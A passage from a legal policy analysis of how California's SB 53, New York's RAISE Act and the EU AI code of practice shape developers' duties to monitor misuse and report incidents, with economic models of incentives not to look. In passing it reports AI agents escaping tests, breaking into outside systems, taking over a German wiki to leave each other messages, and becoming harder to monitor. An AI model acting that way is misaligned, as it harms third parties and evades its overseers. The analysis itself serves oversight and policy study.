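Google DeepMind's wording would be even harder to enforce. By saying it "strives to learn" from its monitoring, the company commits only to an effort, and "may include" leaves it free to choose other safeguards, such as verifying users' identities. The sentence does imply that monitoring mechanisms exist, so abandoning them entirely would be difficult to defend. The document never uses the term "critical safety incident", though Google may rely on other material to comply with California's law. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework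 v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Google does more in practice than this language requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a January 2025 Google report on attempts by scammers and state-aligned groups to misuse its Gemini models, and on the company's detection tools. Google must have looked for misuse to write that report. But a company can shrink a voluntary programme for finding misuse without breaking any law, provided it did not commit in its framework to keeping the programme at a certain size.

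Meta commits in its incident-response section to having a programme that includes outside sources, but doesn't specify methods, staffing or coverage. Outside sources matter particularly for Meta because its framework allows it to release model weights openly, and it normally can't see how people use their own copies.

A framework would create a duty that a court could easily apply only if it stated which products the company monitors, what proportion of their use the monitoring covers and how soon a person reads an alert. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks give none of these details, which may become a problem for the companies from January 2027 under New York's "in detail" standard.

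### Which document counts

Companies often publish several safety documents, but the penalty for non-compliance applies only to the one that serves as the frontier AI framework. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. The company says it covers how Anthropic assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond what the law requires.

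OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its Frontier Governance Framework is its official document for California, while its older Preparedness Framework describes practices that may exceed legal requirements. A company might well be more ambitious in the document it can revise freely, so a reader who finds a strong promise about monitoring has to check which document it is in before treating it as enforceable.

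The same caution applies to general descriptions of practice. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* states that the company regularly updates its detection methods, which is useful evidence that it looks for misuse. But the statement is on a page about voluntary commitments, so California could not penalise Anthropic for breaking its framework merely because the updates stopped.

xAI used its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to declare that it "complies with" California's act. A newer version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and outlines the company's "approach to policies" for reducing significant risks. Neither statement would by itself oblige xAI to monitor anyone. A declaration of compliance adds no promise to those already in the document, and an approach to policies is some way from a description of what staff will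 do.

Microsoft has also had a frontier safety policy since before SB 53 applied. It is one of twelve developers covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. As with the other companies, any duty to look for misuse would come from what Microsoft promises in the framework it publishes for the state laws, not from its inclusion in the comparison.

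### False and misleading statements

An untrue description of monitoring can violate both laws, even if the company gave it voluntarily. Both forbid frontier developers of any size to make "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risks their models pose or the way they manage those risks. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. Under either law, only large developers can face a civil penalty.

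Suppose a company states on its website that it screens all use of its model for help with biological weapons, but the screening doesn't cover the service through which other businesses build the model into their products. The company screens its chatbot, but this other service accounts for half of all use. The statement would break the ban because it is false and concerns the management of a catastrophic risk, even though the company never put it in a framework.

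A true claim can also mislead. If the company had written that "automated systems screen conversations for biological threats", the sentence would be literally true, but many readers would assume that the screening covered nearly everything. Whether that is materially misleading would depend on context, including what the company wrote about its products elsewhere.

The ban does not apply to a statement that both was made in good faith and "was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the executive who approved the claim about biological weapons honestly believed it. The exception would probably protect the company if she had asked the engineers and they had given her a wrong but convincing answer, but her honesty alone would not be enough if she had never asked anyone.

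The rule therefore gives companies a reason to check their monitoring systems before making claims about them, but it doesn't require them to look for misuse. A company that makes no such claims has no reason under the rule to check its systems.

### Risk summaries, employees and the public

Large developers must also give the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California they do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York they need the office's approval for a different schedule. These summaries could reveal an event like OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. They reveal little about misuse by customers, because they cover only use within the company.

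Meta's framework shows how the duty could still encourage some monitoring. Meta writes that its internal-use reports will rely particularly on monitoring and on evaluations linked to the threats it has identified. A company that monitors how its staff use a model may discover an employee misusing it. But the public won't see the results, because late amendments to SB 53 took these assessments out of public disclosure and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

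Employees are probably a better source of information about broken promises. California prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a violation of the act has occurred and reports it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Covered employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk have similar protection.

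A reviewer at the company with the backlog could use this route. She knows about the two-day promise and can see 18,000 unread conversations, so she has good reason to believe her employer is breaking its framework. If the company had promised only to monitor "as appropriate", she would have no clear violation to report and would have to show a specific and substantial danger instead. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* makes a related argument for outlawing lies about framework compliance: a clear legal violation allows existing whistleblower protections to apply.

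The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so a reviewer who works for an outside agency would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law may still protect other employees.

Even if these provisions had been in force, they would not have protected the OpenAI employees in the Tumbler Ridge case if those employees had gone to the Canadian police themselves. The act does not cover a planned shooting, and its listed recipients do not include foreign police.

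For employees who do qualify, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee proves that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure, and normally share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. Because the law depends on what a company knows, these reports can matter later. If a reviewer reports through the channel that a user's conversations match an attack in the news, the company will find it hard to claim that nobody senior knew. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, as MultiState also notes.

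Members of the public can file incident reports in both states, and a victim, journalist or researcher might know about harm that the developer has missed. But the state offices are required to review only the reports from developers; they "may" review those from the public.

Neither act requires the office to pass a report from a member of the public on to the developer. Suppose a man carries out a chemical attack, and his sister finds detailed advice from a chatbot on his laptop and sends it to the state. The state has strong evidence, but the developer may still know nothing, in which case its reporting deadline has not started. If the office contacts the company to ask about the conversation, New York's 72-hour deadline could start running then.

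### Who checks, and does the law reward saying less?

None of these routes involves a regular check by the state. SB 53 requires no audit of whether a company follows its framework and assigns no agency to inspect the company's monitoring. The attorney general can gather evidence once an investigation begins, but needs a reason to open one. If monitoring fails, that reason will most likely be an employee's disclosure or a disaster. New York's law is much the same, since the final RAISE Act omits the third-party audits that MultiState found in earlier drafts.

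Frameworks must describe how companies use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards, but this is a weak substitute for an audit. OpenAI, for example, writes that it "may" seek input from external experts. An expert who tests before release whether a model helps with weapons also can't learn how many alerts the company will leave unread after release.

Without regular checks, the penalties give a cautious lawyer a reason to remove detail from the company's framework. A company that promises to read alerts within two days can be caught missing the deadline. Promising to read them "promptly" is much safer, and merely listing human review among the tools it may use is safer still. The ban on misleading statements adds to this incentive, because each specific claim about monitoring might turn out to be wrong. A company with an excellent detection system could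 therefore publish a vague framework, and readers could not distinguish it from a company with a poor system.

The acts still require a large developer to address all ten subjects in its framework and to review the framework every year. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Leaving these out is itself a violation. Anthropic defends the remaining flexibility, arguing that fixed technical approaches may not make sense over time.

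This does more to address the worry that companies will say nothing than the worry that they will be vague. Existing frameworks show that a company can address every subject and still commit itself to very little. Companies also publish their reports on new models before or at release, when there is no record of how well they monitored the models' use. No provision requires a company to disclose publicly, at a later date, how many alerts it received or how many it read. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the act for lacking minimum standards. Such standards would limit how little a company could promise.

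Some vagueness is justified. If a developer published the score at which its classifier flags a conversation, people seeking help with a weapon could reword their requests until they scored below it. Both acts allow companies to redact published documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore write precise monitoring commitments, redact the sensitive numbers from the public version, and still leave the attorney general a complete text to compare with what its staff did.

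## What does the EU code require a developer to look for?

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must monitor its model for as long as the model is on the market and check sources such as news and police reports for serious incidents. It would break this commitment if it only waited for complaints, which California's law arguably allows. The developer still chooses most of its own methods, and its deadline for reporting an incident starts only when it becomes aware that its model was involved.

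### The law behind the code

The duty comes from Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's name for the most advanced models. Systemic risks are dangers that come from these models' capabilities and could spread widely across the EU. Providers must assess and reduce these risks, track and document serious incidents, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

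Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet the EU definition, whereas the state laws generally require far greater harm before misuse is reportable. The EU definition does not list things the model must have done, so it can cover a shooting, or a hack that a human directed at every step. The word "indirectly" matters for misuse because the model then contributes to the harm through a human's actions.

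Article 55 does not define "keep track of", so a company could read it as a duty to record the incidents it happens to hear about. Signatories to the code accept a more active reading by committing to particular steps for finding incidents.

Signatories of the safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the European Commission says "most of the relevant providers" have signed the code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting, write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so.

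Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not of the code. To fine a signatory that stopped monitoring its model, the Commission would have to argue that the company was no longer assessing risks or keeping track of incidents as Article 55 requires. The company's failure to follow the code would probably be the Commission's best evidence.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm blog. The maximum for a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros would be 600 million euros, while California can seek at most a million dollars per violation. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance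 dialogues, and to use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55.

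In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks, in which AI agents from both companies escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Her wording suggests that the office regards monitoring of use as part of what the Act requires.

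By late November the Commission was also asking both companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. There is therefore no decision yet on how much monitoring is enough.

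These investigations might not settle the question for misuse either. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face hack outside the reporting rules, while Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable. The exemption isn't at issue when a customer misuses a released model.

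### What signatories must gather after release

Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, commits signatories to "appropriate post-market monitoring". The information a company gathers this way must help it decide whether its model's systemic risks are still acceptable and whether to update its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the company considers those risks acceptable. Signatories also use their best efforts to gather information for forecasting when their future models will become more dangerous.

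Every signatory has to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must add any other systemic risks it identifies. A Russian influence campaign like the one OpenAI disclosed in 2026 could therefore be relevant to the monitoring, but probably not the ChatGPT dating scam, which was an ordinary fraud.

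The monitoring must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and what effects it has. Measure 3.5 also lists eleven example methods, grouped here by where the information comes from.

| Source of information | Example methods | What they might reveal about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the company | User feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; bug bounties; frequent talks with affected groups | A victim's complaint, or a trick for getting round the model's refusals |
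| Studies of the model | Community tests and public leaderboards; research with universities, civil society or regulators | Whether the model can give dangerous help, but not who has asked for it |
| Public material | Monitoring software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use | Malware the model helped to write, or users sharing ways to defeat its safeguards |
| The company's own systems and records | Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs; information on broken usage rules and the incidents that follow; monitoring of things outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning | Particular accounts that are seeking harmful help |

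Signatories must "take into account" these methods, which means considering them but not necessarily using them all. A company could reasonably decide that a bug bounty would produce little information about biological weapons. But it would struggle to justify rejecting everything in the bottom row, because the other methods rarely reveal what happens in private conversations. Signatories must also record the key decisions in their risk assessment and show the record to the AI Office on request, so a company that rejected logging should be ready to explain why.

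The firmest requirement in Measure 3.5 is that signatories who build their model into their own products must monitor how it behaves there. OpenAI therefore can't monitor public forums and ignore ChatGPT. The requirement doesn't cover products that other firms build on the model, or copies that people run on their own computers. The general duty to monitor still applies in those cases, but the company has to rely more on public material and on what others tell it.

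Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt only if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. Signatories can't normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator might find that the model gives instructions for making a nerve agent once someone removes its safeguards, but wouldn't learn whether any customer had asked for them.

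A separate commitment may require closer attention to individual conversations. Measure 5.1 requires signatories to put appropriate safeguards in place, and its examples include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs. A classifier that blocks requests for help with a weapon would count. Monitoring and filtering are again one option among several, and a company could instead rely on training its model to refuse such requests or on limiting access to customers it has vetted.

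### Searching for serious incidents

Measure 9.1 deals directly with finding serious incidents, including those that don't involve one of the systemic risks. Signatories must consider the same eleven methods and must also review outside sources of information. The measure gives news coverage, police reports, social media, academic research and databases of past incidents as examples.

Signatories must also make it easier for users, other firms and the public to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the company or the authorities. This is especially useful when another firm runs the model, since that firm will often see misuse first.

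The code is less clear about how far a company must follow up what it reads. Suppose a man releases toxic gas in a European railway station and the police name him three days later. A signatory that reviews the news will learn of the attack and his name, but not whether he used its model. Measure 9.1 doesn't specify whether the company must then search its accounts for him. But signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and chemical attacks are one of those risks, so not checking would be hard to justify. The case for checking would be weaker if the man had used a knife and nobody had mentioned a chatbot.

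Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how useful these sources could be, although they were malfunctions rather than misuse. In the spring, the agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to leave messages for one another. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that watching public forums for patterns of use, one of the code's eleven examples, could have detected this. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The code's example about public forums also covers software repositories. OpenAI responded that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

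Neither case proves that OpenAI broke its commitments. It is not publicly known which of these methods OpenAI was using at the time. Measure 3.5 also might not have applied if the agents were running on unreleased models, because post-market monitoring covers only models already on the market.

The two cases also show that the reporting threshold is unsettled. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson confirming that it had. Hennis doubts that the wiki case met the legal definition, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the damage to property was slight.

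### When the reporting deadline starts

Once a signatory finds a serious incident, Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for an initial report according to the harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
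| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". The deadlines also apply if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, which is close to New York's reasonable-belief wording. A company that neither knows nor suspects that its model was used has no deadline, as in California and New York.

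In the railway station attack used earlier to compare California and New York, a reviewer found the attacker's conversations on 9 March 2027, after the gas had seriously injured 60 people. If the attack had happened in the EU, a signatory would have had to report by 24 March, which is the same day as the earlier of California's two possible deadlines and twelve days after New York's. If one of the victims had died, the EU deadline would have been 19 March.

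The code lists cyberattacks, although the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them by name. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that a hack with no victims and little damage isn't a serious incident. A signatory would find that harder to argue because it has accepted a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. The Act sets no fixed deadline for developers that haven't signed, requiring them only to report "without undue delay".

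Measure 9.2 sets out what the company has to report. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the events that led to it, the evidence of the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report, due within 60 days of resolution, must also analyse the root cause, including the user's inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

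Signatories must therefore investigate the incidents they know about. But they only have to report "to the best of their knowledge", and can record that something is missing. A company that deleted the conversations before anyone suspected a crime might have little to put in the analysis. Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their incident information for at least five years, but doesn't specify which conversations they must log. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes reforms that include a rule on what data developers must preserve.

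The code also covers near misses, which the state laws leave out. Suppose a user gets working instructions for a nerve agent from a model, and the police arrest him before he can use them. No serious incident has occurred, so none of the deadlines for reporting one apply. But if the arrest materially undermines the company's case that its model's risks are acceptable, the company must update its Model Report within a reasonable time and give the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The authorities would then learn of the problem, perhaps weeks or months later. GovAI wants mandatory incident reporting to cover near misses.

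### How much the company decides

The word "appropriate" gives signatories considerable freedom, but less than a company has when it uses the same word in its California framework. The chapter's glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. Best practice means what developers of these models accept as most effective at the time. If nearly all of them ran classifiers over their chatbots' conversations, a signatory that ran none would need a convincing alternative. In California, the same company could leave classifiers out of its framework.

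A bigger limit is that the monitoring is meant to help signatories judge how dangerous their models are, and a company can often do that without catching each person who misuses one. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and 50 of them seek serious help with a toxin. A company that examines a random 1 per cent of conversations will find one of the 50 about every two days. After three months it will have found roughly 45, which is enough for a rough estimate of how common the problem is. It will have missed about 4,450 others, which may include one from somebody planning an attack.

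The AI Office would have to argue whether such a sample is appropriate, and the courts would ultimately decide. The office would need staff who understand detection systems well enough to challenge a company's choices. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A company might also examine less to protect privacy, and the code refers to "privacy-preserving" logging.

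### A hospital attack under the code and under SB 53

The following case is invented. A large frontier developer that has signed the code releases a chatbot in California and the EU in January 2027. In March, a man with little programming experience starts using it to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. He tests each piece himself and tells the model what to fix. On 10 May he locks the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and a patient dies because doctors have to postpone an operation. The hospital restores its systems within a week.

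| Date in 2027 | Duties under the EU code | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| January to 9 May: nobody at the company suspects anything | Monitor the model inside the chatbot for information about cyberattack risk; consider methods such as logging and checking known malware; record key decisions; give outside evaluators access | Carry out whatever monitoring the company promised in its framework |
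| 10 May: the attack is in the news | Review media and police reports for signs of a serious incident | Nothing more, unless the framework promises it |
| 20 May: a security firm publishes the malware and suggests that a chatbot wrote it | Consider the new evidence, and probably check it against the company's own records | Nothing more, unless the framework promises it |
| 24 May: the company matches the malware to the man's account | Report the cyberattack by 29 May and the death by 3 June | No report |

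The code doesn't guarantee that the company will notice him before 10 May. If the company ran a sensible monitoring system and his requests looked like those of an ordinary programmer, it has probably kept its commitments. If it monitored nothing, it was already breaking them in January, whether or not he later attacked anyone.

SB 53 would require the company to do the same work before the attack only if it had promised to in its framework. California would not require the company to report the attack even if the chat logs contained a full confession, because a human directed the attack throughout and the harm was far too small.

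The EU deadline still depends on the match on 24 May. If the company ignored the security firm's findings and never checked its records, it would not become aware of its model's involvement and the five days would not begin. But the Commission could ask what the company did with the published malware and pursue the company for failing to look, without having to prove that it knew.

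## Does a duty tied to knowledge reward not looking?

In theory, a duty to report known incidents can reward a developer for not looking for them. If reporting is expensive, the developer can avoid the expense by not learning of incidents it would have to report. In practice, the large developers do look for misuse, because looking benefits them in ways that have little to do with reportable incidents. Those benefits are weakest for the rare, catastrophic misuse that the state laws cover.

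### What economists expect

Economists studied this problem for manufacturers and employers long before frontier AI laws existed. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell asked when the threat of being sued gives a company a reason to find out how dangerous its activity is. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), he found that strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, gives the right incentive. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, and the incentive depends on whether courts also judge its decision to stay uninformed.

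An invented case shows why. A company's product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the company can find out which. Both kinds have a 10 per cent chance of an accident, which would do $10 million of damage if the product is safe and $100 million if it is dangerous. A $5 million safeguard would cut the chance to 2 per cent. For a dangerous product, the safeguard prevents $8 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying. It isn't worth buying for a safe product, or when the company doesn't know which kind it has, because it would then prevent only $4.4 million on average.

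| Rule | Company's expected cost if it stays ignorant | Expected cost if it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| Negligence, judged only on what the company knew | Nothing | $2.5 million |
| Negligence, where failing to investigate is itself careless | $5.5 million | $2.5 million |

These figures leave out the cost of the investigation. A company judged only on what it knew does best by not investigating, because without knowledge of the risk it had no reason to buy the safeguard and so was not careless. If it investigates, it has an even chance of learning that it must spend $5 million. A reporting duty triggered by knowledge has the same weakness, because it doesn't require a developer to report what it doesn't know.

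Insurance can make ignorance even more attractive. A company that hasn't investigated its risk can buy insurance at the price for an average risk, while one that investigates may learn that its risk is higher and that it must pay more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that when insurance is available, information can have negative value for a cautious company, even under strict liability.

A duty to disclose can discourage research even if nobody can sue. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared requiring firms to disclose what they know about their products' dangers with letting them stay silent. Let h be the harm a product does and π(h) the firm's profit when customers expect that harm. Under mandatory disclosure, the value to the firm of learning h is E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), which is its average profit when customers know the true harm minus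 its profit when they assume the average harm. The value is higher under voluntary disclosure because the firm can publish good news and withhold bad news.

Suppose a firm's product is equally likely to be mild or harmful. The firm would earn $64,000 if customers knew the product was mild, $16,000 if they knew it was harmful, and $36,000 if they assumed the average. If the firm must disclose what it learns, testing raises its average profit from $36,000 to $40,000, so it won't pay $10,000 for a test. If it may stay silent, customers become suspicious of silence, but they can't treat it as proof of harm because some silent firms haven't tested. A silent firm might then earn only $25,000. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning $64,000 by disclosing a mild result or $25,000 by withholding a harmful one, an average of $44,500. The test is now worth $19,500, so the firm buys it.

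Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. Mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal the bad news they have, but more firms test when disclosure is voluntary. They note that mandatory disclosure would not harm research if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, but that regulators know too little to do this well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

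Their result applies only partly to SB 53. In their model, disclosure hurts a firm because customers read it and buy less. Customers won't see a developer's report to California's emergency office, so the developer has more to fear from regulators, courts and leaks.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) studies companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) restates its argument. Monitoring lowers the fines a company can expect by deterring some employees from breaking the law. It also raises those expected fines by revealing crimes that would have stayed hidden, since the authorities may obtain whatever the company finds. Arlen and Kraakman call this second result the liability enhancement effect.

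In their example, five employees commit a crime if nobody monitors them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each crime, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit the crime, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines as well as the cost of monitoring. Monitoring reduces crime but leaves the company worse off. No fine is large enough to make monitoring worthwhile, because a larger fine increases the company's expected fines more with monitoring than without it.

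Monitoring sometimes deters enough crime to reduce a company's fines, but the company will still monitor too little. Arlen and Kraakman give a variant in which monitoring cuts the crimes from five to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three. Monitoring prevents three crimes but lowers the company's expected fines by only a third of one fine.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour making at least part of the penalty depend on whether the company monitored. Suppose a company that monitors properly pays no fine, and one that doesn't pays twice the cost of monitoring for each detected crime. In the example with five crimes, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay one such fine, which is twice what monitoring would cost. Courts would have to judge what proper monitoring is. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will make mistakes, but expect even a badly specified duty to lead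 to some monitoring, whereas strict liability may lead to none.

A chatbot's users are not its developer's employees, and the developer isn't automatically liable for their crimes. But like an employer, a developer that looks for misconduct creates records that outsiders can later use against it. Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, whose own documents and taped telephone calls gave the government evidence of its alleged wrongdoing.

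### A developer's calculation

A short formula captures the same reasoning for an AI developer. A developer that cares only about money will monitor its users if

q(d − d0)(B − R) > m

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of a reportable incident in a given year | 0.1 |
| d | Chance that the developer finds the incident if it monitors | 0.8 |
| d0 | Chance that it finds the incident anyway, for example through the police | 0.2 |
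| B | What the developer gains from finding it, such as the chance to repair a safeguard | $5 million |
| R | What it costs to have found and reported it, including lawyers, investigations and lost business | $20 million |
| m | Yearly cost of monitoring | $1 million |

Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an incident, and monitoring raises the developer's chance of finding it by 60 percentage points. Monitoring therefore has a 6 per cent chance each year of finding an incident the developer would otherwise have missed. Finding one gains the developer $5 million but loses it $20 million, so the expected net loss is 6 per cent of $15 million, or $900,000 a year. Monitoring also costs $1 million a year, which brings the developer's total expected loss to $1.9 million a year.

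The duty to report accounts for $1.2 million of this loss, or 6 per cent of R. Without any duty, monitoring would still lose $700,000, because finding an incident isn't worth enough to this developer to cover the cost of searching. At these figures, the law makes monitoring less attractive but doesn't change the developer's decision not to monitor.

A duty to report changes whether the developer monitors only if finding an incident is worth between about $16.7 million and $36.7 million to the developer. Below that range the developer wouldn't monitor either way, and above it the developer would monitor despite the duty. If finding the incident were worth $30 million, for example, the developer would gain $800,000 a year by monitoring without a duty to report and lose $400,000 a year with one.

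The formula also leaves out the benefit to people other than the developer. If finding the incident would prevent $200 million of harm to them, monitoring would be worth $12 million a year to them, far more than it costs. The developer has no financial reason to count that benefit unless a court, a regulator or a customer makes it.

### Why a higher fine for hiding doesn't help

Raising the fine for failing to report, in order to discourage secrecy, would give a developer that knows of nothing to report no reason to start looking. The fine applies only to developers that have already learned something.

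A duty tied to knowledge can even make a developer stop looking for incidents. A developer that finds an incident can report it or hide it, and one guided only by money will choose whichever is cheaper. Reporting costs $20 million, while hiding costs, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The next table assumes that this chance is one in four and that the developer gains $5 million from finding the incident whether or not it reports it.

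| Fine for hiding | Expected cost of hiding | What the developer does with an incident it finds | Yearly result of monitoring, if monitoring costs $1 million | Yearly result, if monitoring costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $250,000 | Hides it | Loses $715,000 | Gains $85,000 |
| $40 million | $10 million | Hides it | Loses $1.3 million | Loses $500,000 |
| $100 million | $25 million | Reports it | Loses $1.9 million | Loses $1.1 million |
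| $1 billion | $250 million | Reports it | Loses $1.9 million | Loses $1.1 million |

The top row corresponds to California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A fine that small barely discourages looking for incidents, but only because a developer that finds one can hide it and risk little. At $40 million, a developer with low monitoring costs stops looking, though it would still hide any incident it learned of. At $100 million, it would report such an incident but still wouldn't look for any. Raising the fine further changes nothing, because a developer that reports what it knows never pays it.

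The higher fine still does some good. With the $1 million fine and the cheaper monitoring, the developer has an 8 per cent chance each year of finding an incident, but does not report what it finds. With the $100 million fine, it has a 2 per cent chance of learning of one, from the police or the press, and reports what it learns. The state receives more reports but the developer knows about fewer incidents, so the number of reports alone is a misleading measure of whether the law has worked.

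### How far the calculation can be trusted

A chance of one in ten is far too high for the events that California and New York define as critical safety incidents. If such an incident happened to a developer once in a thousand years, and everything else in the first table stayed the same, the $15 million net loss from finding it would reduce the value of monitoring by only $9,000 a year. The duty to report would then hardly affect the decision to monitor. A narrow definition makes the law less useful but also less likely to discourage monitoring.

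But an attack that kills or injures more than 50 people could cost a developer much more than $20 million. If finding and reporting its model's part in such an attack exposed the company to $2 billion in claims, the reduction would be about $1.2 million a year even at odds of one in a thousand. Fear of ruinous lawsuits could therefore discourage monitoring much more than the statutory penalties do.

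R should include only costs that the developer could have avoided by not looking. If detectives would have found the conversations on the attacker's phone anyway, many of the same lawsuits would have followed. If $15 million of the $20 million in costs would have arisen regardless, finding the incident adds $5 million in costs and brings $5 million in benefits, so the developer loses only what it spends on monitoring. The developer gains most from not looking when nobody else is likely to discover the incident.

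The formula treats q as fixed, but monitoring can also prevent incidents. Suppose an incident costs the developer $50 million whether or not the developer finds it, perhaps because governments restrict its products afterwards. If banning dangerous users early cuts the chance of an incident from 10 to 5 per cent, the developer saves $2.5 million a year and has fewer incidents to report. With the other figures unchanged, monitoring now gains the developer $1.2 million a year instead of losing it $1.9 million. Arlen and Kraakman describe this deterrent effect, which in this example outweighs the cost of knowing more.

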